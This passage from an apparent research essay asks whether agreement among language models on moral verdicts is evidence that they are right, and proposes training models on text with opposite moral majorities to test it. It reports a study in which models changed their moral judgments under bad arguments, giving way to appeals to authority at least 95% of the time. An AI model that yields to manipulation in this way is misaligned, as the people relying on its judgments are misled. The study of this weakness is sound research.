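If many models reach the same moral verdict, the hospital might take this as evidence that the verdict is right. Models do organise moral and political ideas in similar ways. Reblitz-Richardson found nearly the same overlap between the six moral directions in two models with different architectures, although one laboratory had built both and trained them on comparable text. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how relations between concepts, such as how closely "feminine" aligned with "good", changed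 when a model switched from a conservative to a liberal persona. Across eight models from four families, these changes had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models.

The researchers also used word2vec, an older and much simpler method that represents words by the words that appear near them. They trained one version on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and another on conservative ones. The differences between the two versions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the persona differences in the language models. Word2vec does not reason about politics or morality, so patterns in human writing are probably enough to produce much of the agreement among the language models.

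As with Lewis's witnesses, agreement counts for much less when the sources are not independent. Suppose we start with even odds that the nurse did wrong. Five models, each with a 70% chance of being right, then all classify the nurse's action as wrong. If their errors are independent, the odds become (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, but if all five learned the verdict from the same writers, the odds are only 7 to 3. Nobody knows whether 70% is accurate for moral claims, or whether the models do better than chance.

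Agreement between models is also a poor guide to what any one model believes. A model can hold a belief that no other model shares, and the consensus would recur across models whether or not they believed it. Agreement between repeated tests of the same model is more relevant, especially if the verdict stays the same when the model is given good arguments on both sides.

However, models yield to bad arguments. Huang and colleagues took 40 moral responses and challenged each with a consequentialist reframing, an appeal to authority and emotional manipulation. The models reported changing their judgment, at least in part, after 68% of the challenges to responses that had kept to one theory and 88% of the challenges to the others. Appeals to authority succeeded at least 95% of the time for both groups of responses. If several models agreed after a debate, they might have yielded to the same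 pressure. The hospital could check for this by changing the order of the arguments and including some deliberately poor ones.

### Training models on different moral majorities

Changing the training text would test more directly whether models agree because they learned from the same writing or because each reached moral insight independently. A researcher could prepare two large collections of writing that describe the same events but differ in most writers' moral views. In one, most writers would condemn eating factory-farmed meat and excuse nurses who break protocol to relieve pain. In the other, most would take the opposite view on both. The researcher would train several models on each collection from different random starting points, run the same label-free search on all of them and compare the labels it assigns.

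The list of claims should include two kinds of control. One is a factual claim that most writers in one collection get wrong even though the collection contains evidence against it, as with the patient whose slow breathing points to a faulty pump. The other is a moral view that rests on such an error, such as the view that a way of killing fish is acceptable because fish feel no pain. The table shows whether models trained on the two collections should agree under each of three hypotheses about what the labels follow.

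| Type of claim | Majority opinion | Opinion corrected by facts | Moral insight as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim with a mistaken majority | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Moral claim that rests on a factual error | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Moral claim on which only values differ | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

Only the bottom row distinguishes moral insight from good factual reasoning. The top row shows whether the models can correct a majority at all. If they can't find the faulty pump, we would learn very little from their failure to agree about ethics.

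Preparing the two collections would be difficult because moral views affect what people do as well as what they say. A society that condemned factory farming would have different laws, jobs and recipes, so the collections could not describe exactly the same events. The researcher would also have to decide whether to include dissenters. If both collections contained a few eloquent opponents of factory farming, all the models might adopt that persona and agree for that reason. Removing the dissenters would prevent this, but it might also remove arguments the models needed to reason well.

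Agreement in the bottom row could still have several explanations. The models would share an architecture, and words such as "cruel" would carry disapproval in both collections. The writers would also share many human needs, which a constructivist might see as the basis of morality and a realist might see as a common source of bias. Disagreement would be just as hard to interpret, because a realist could say the models were too poor at moral reasoning to find the truth.
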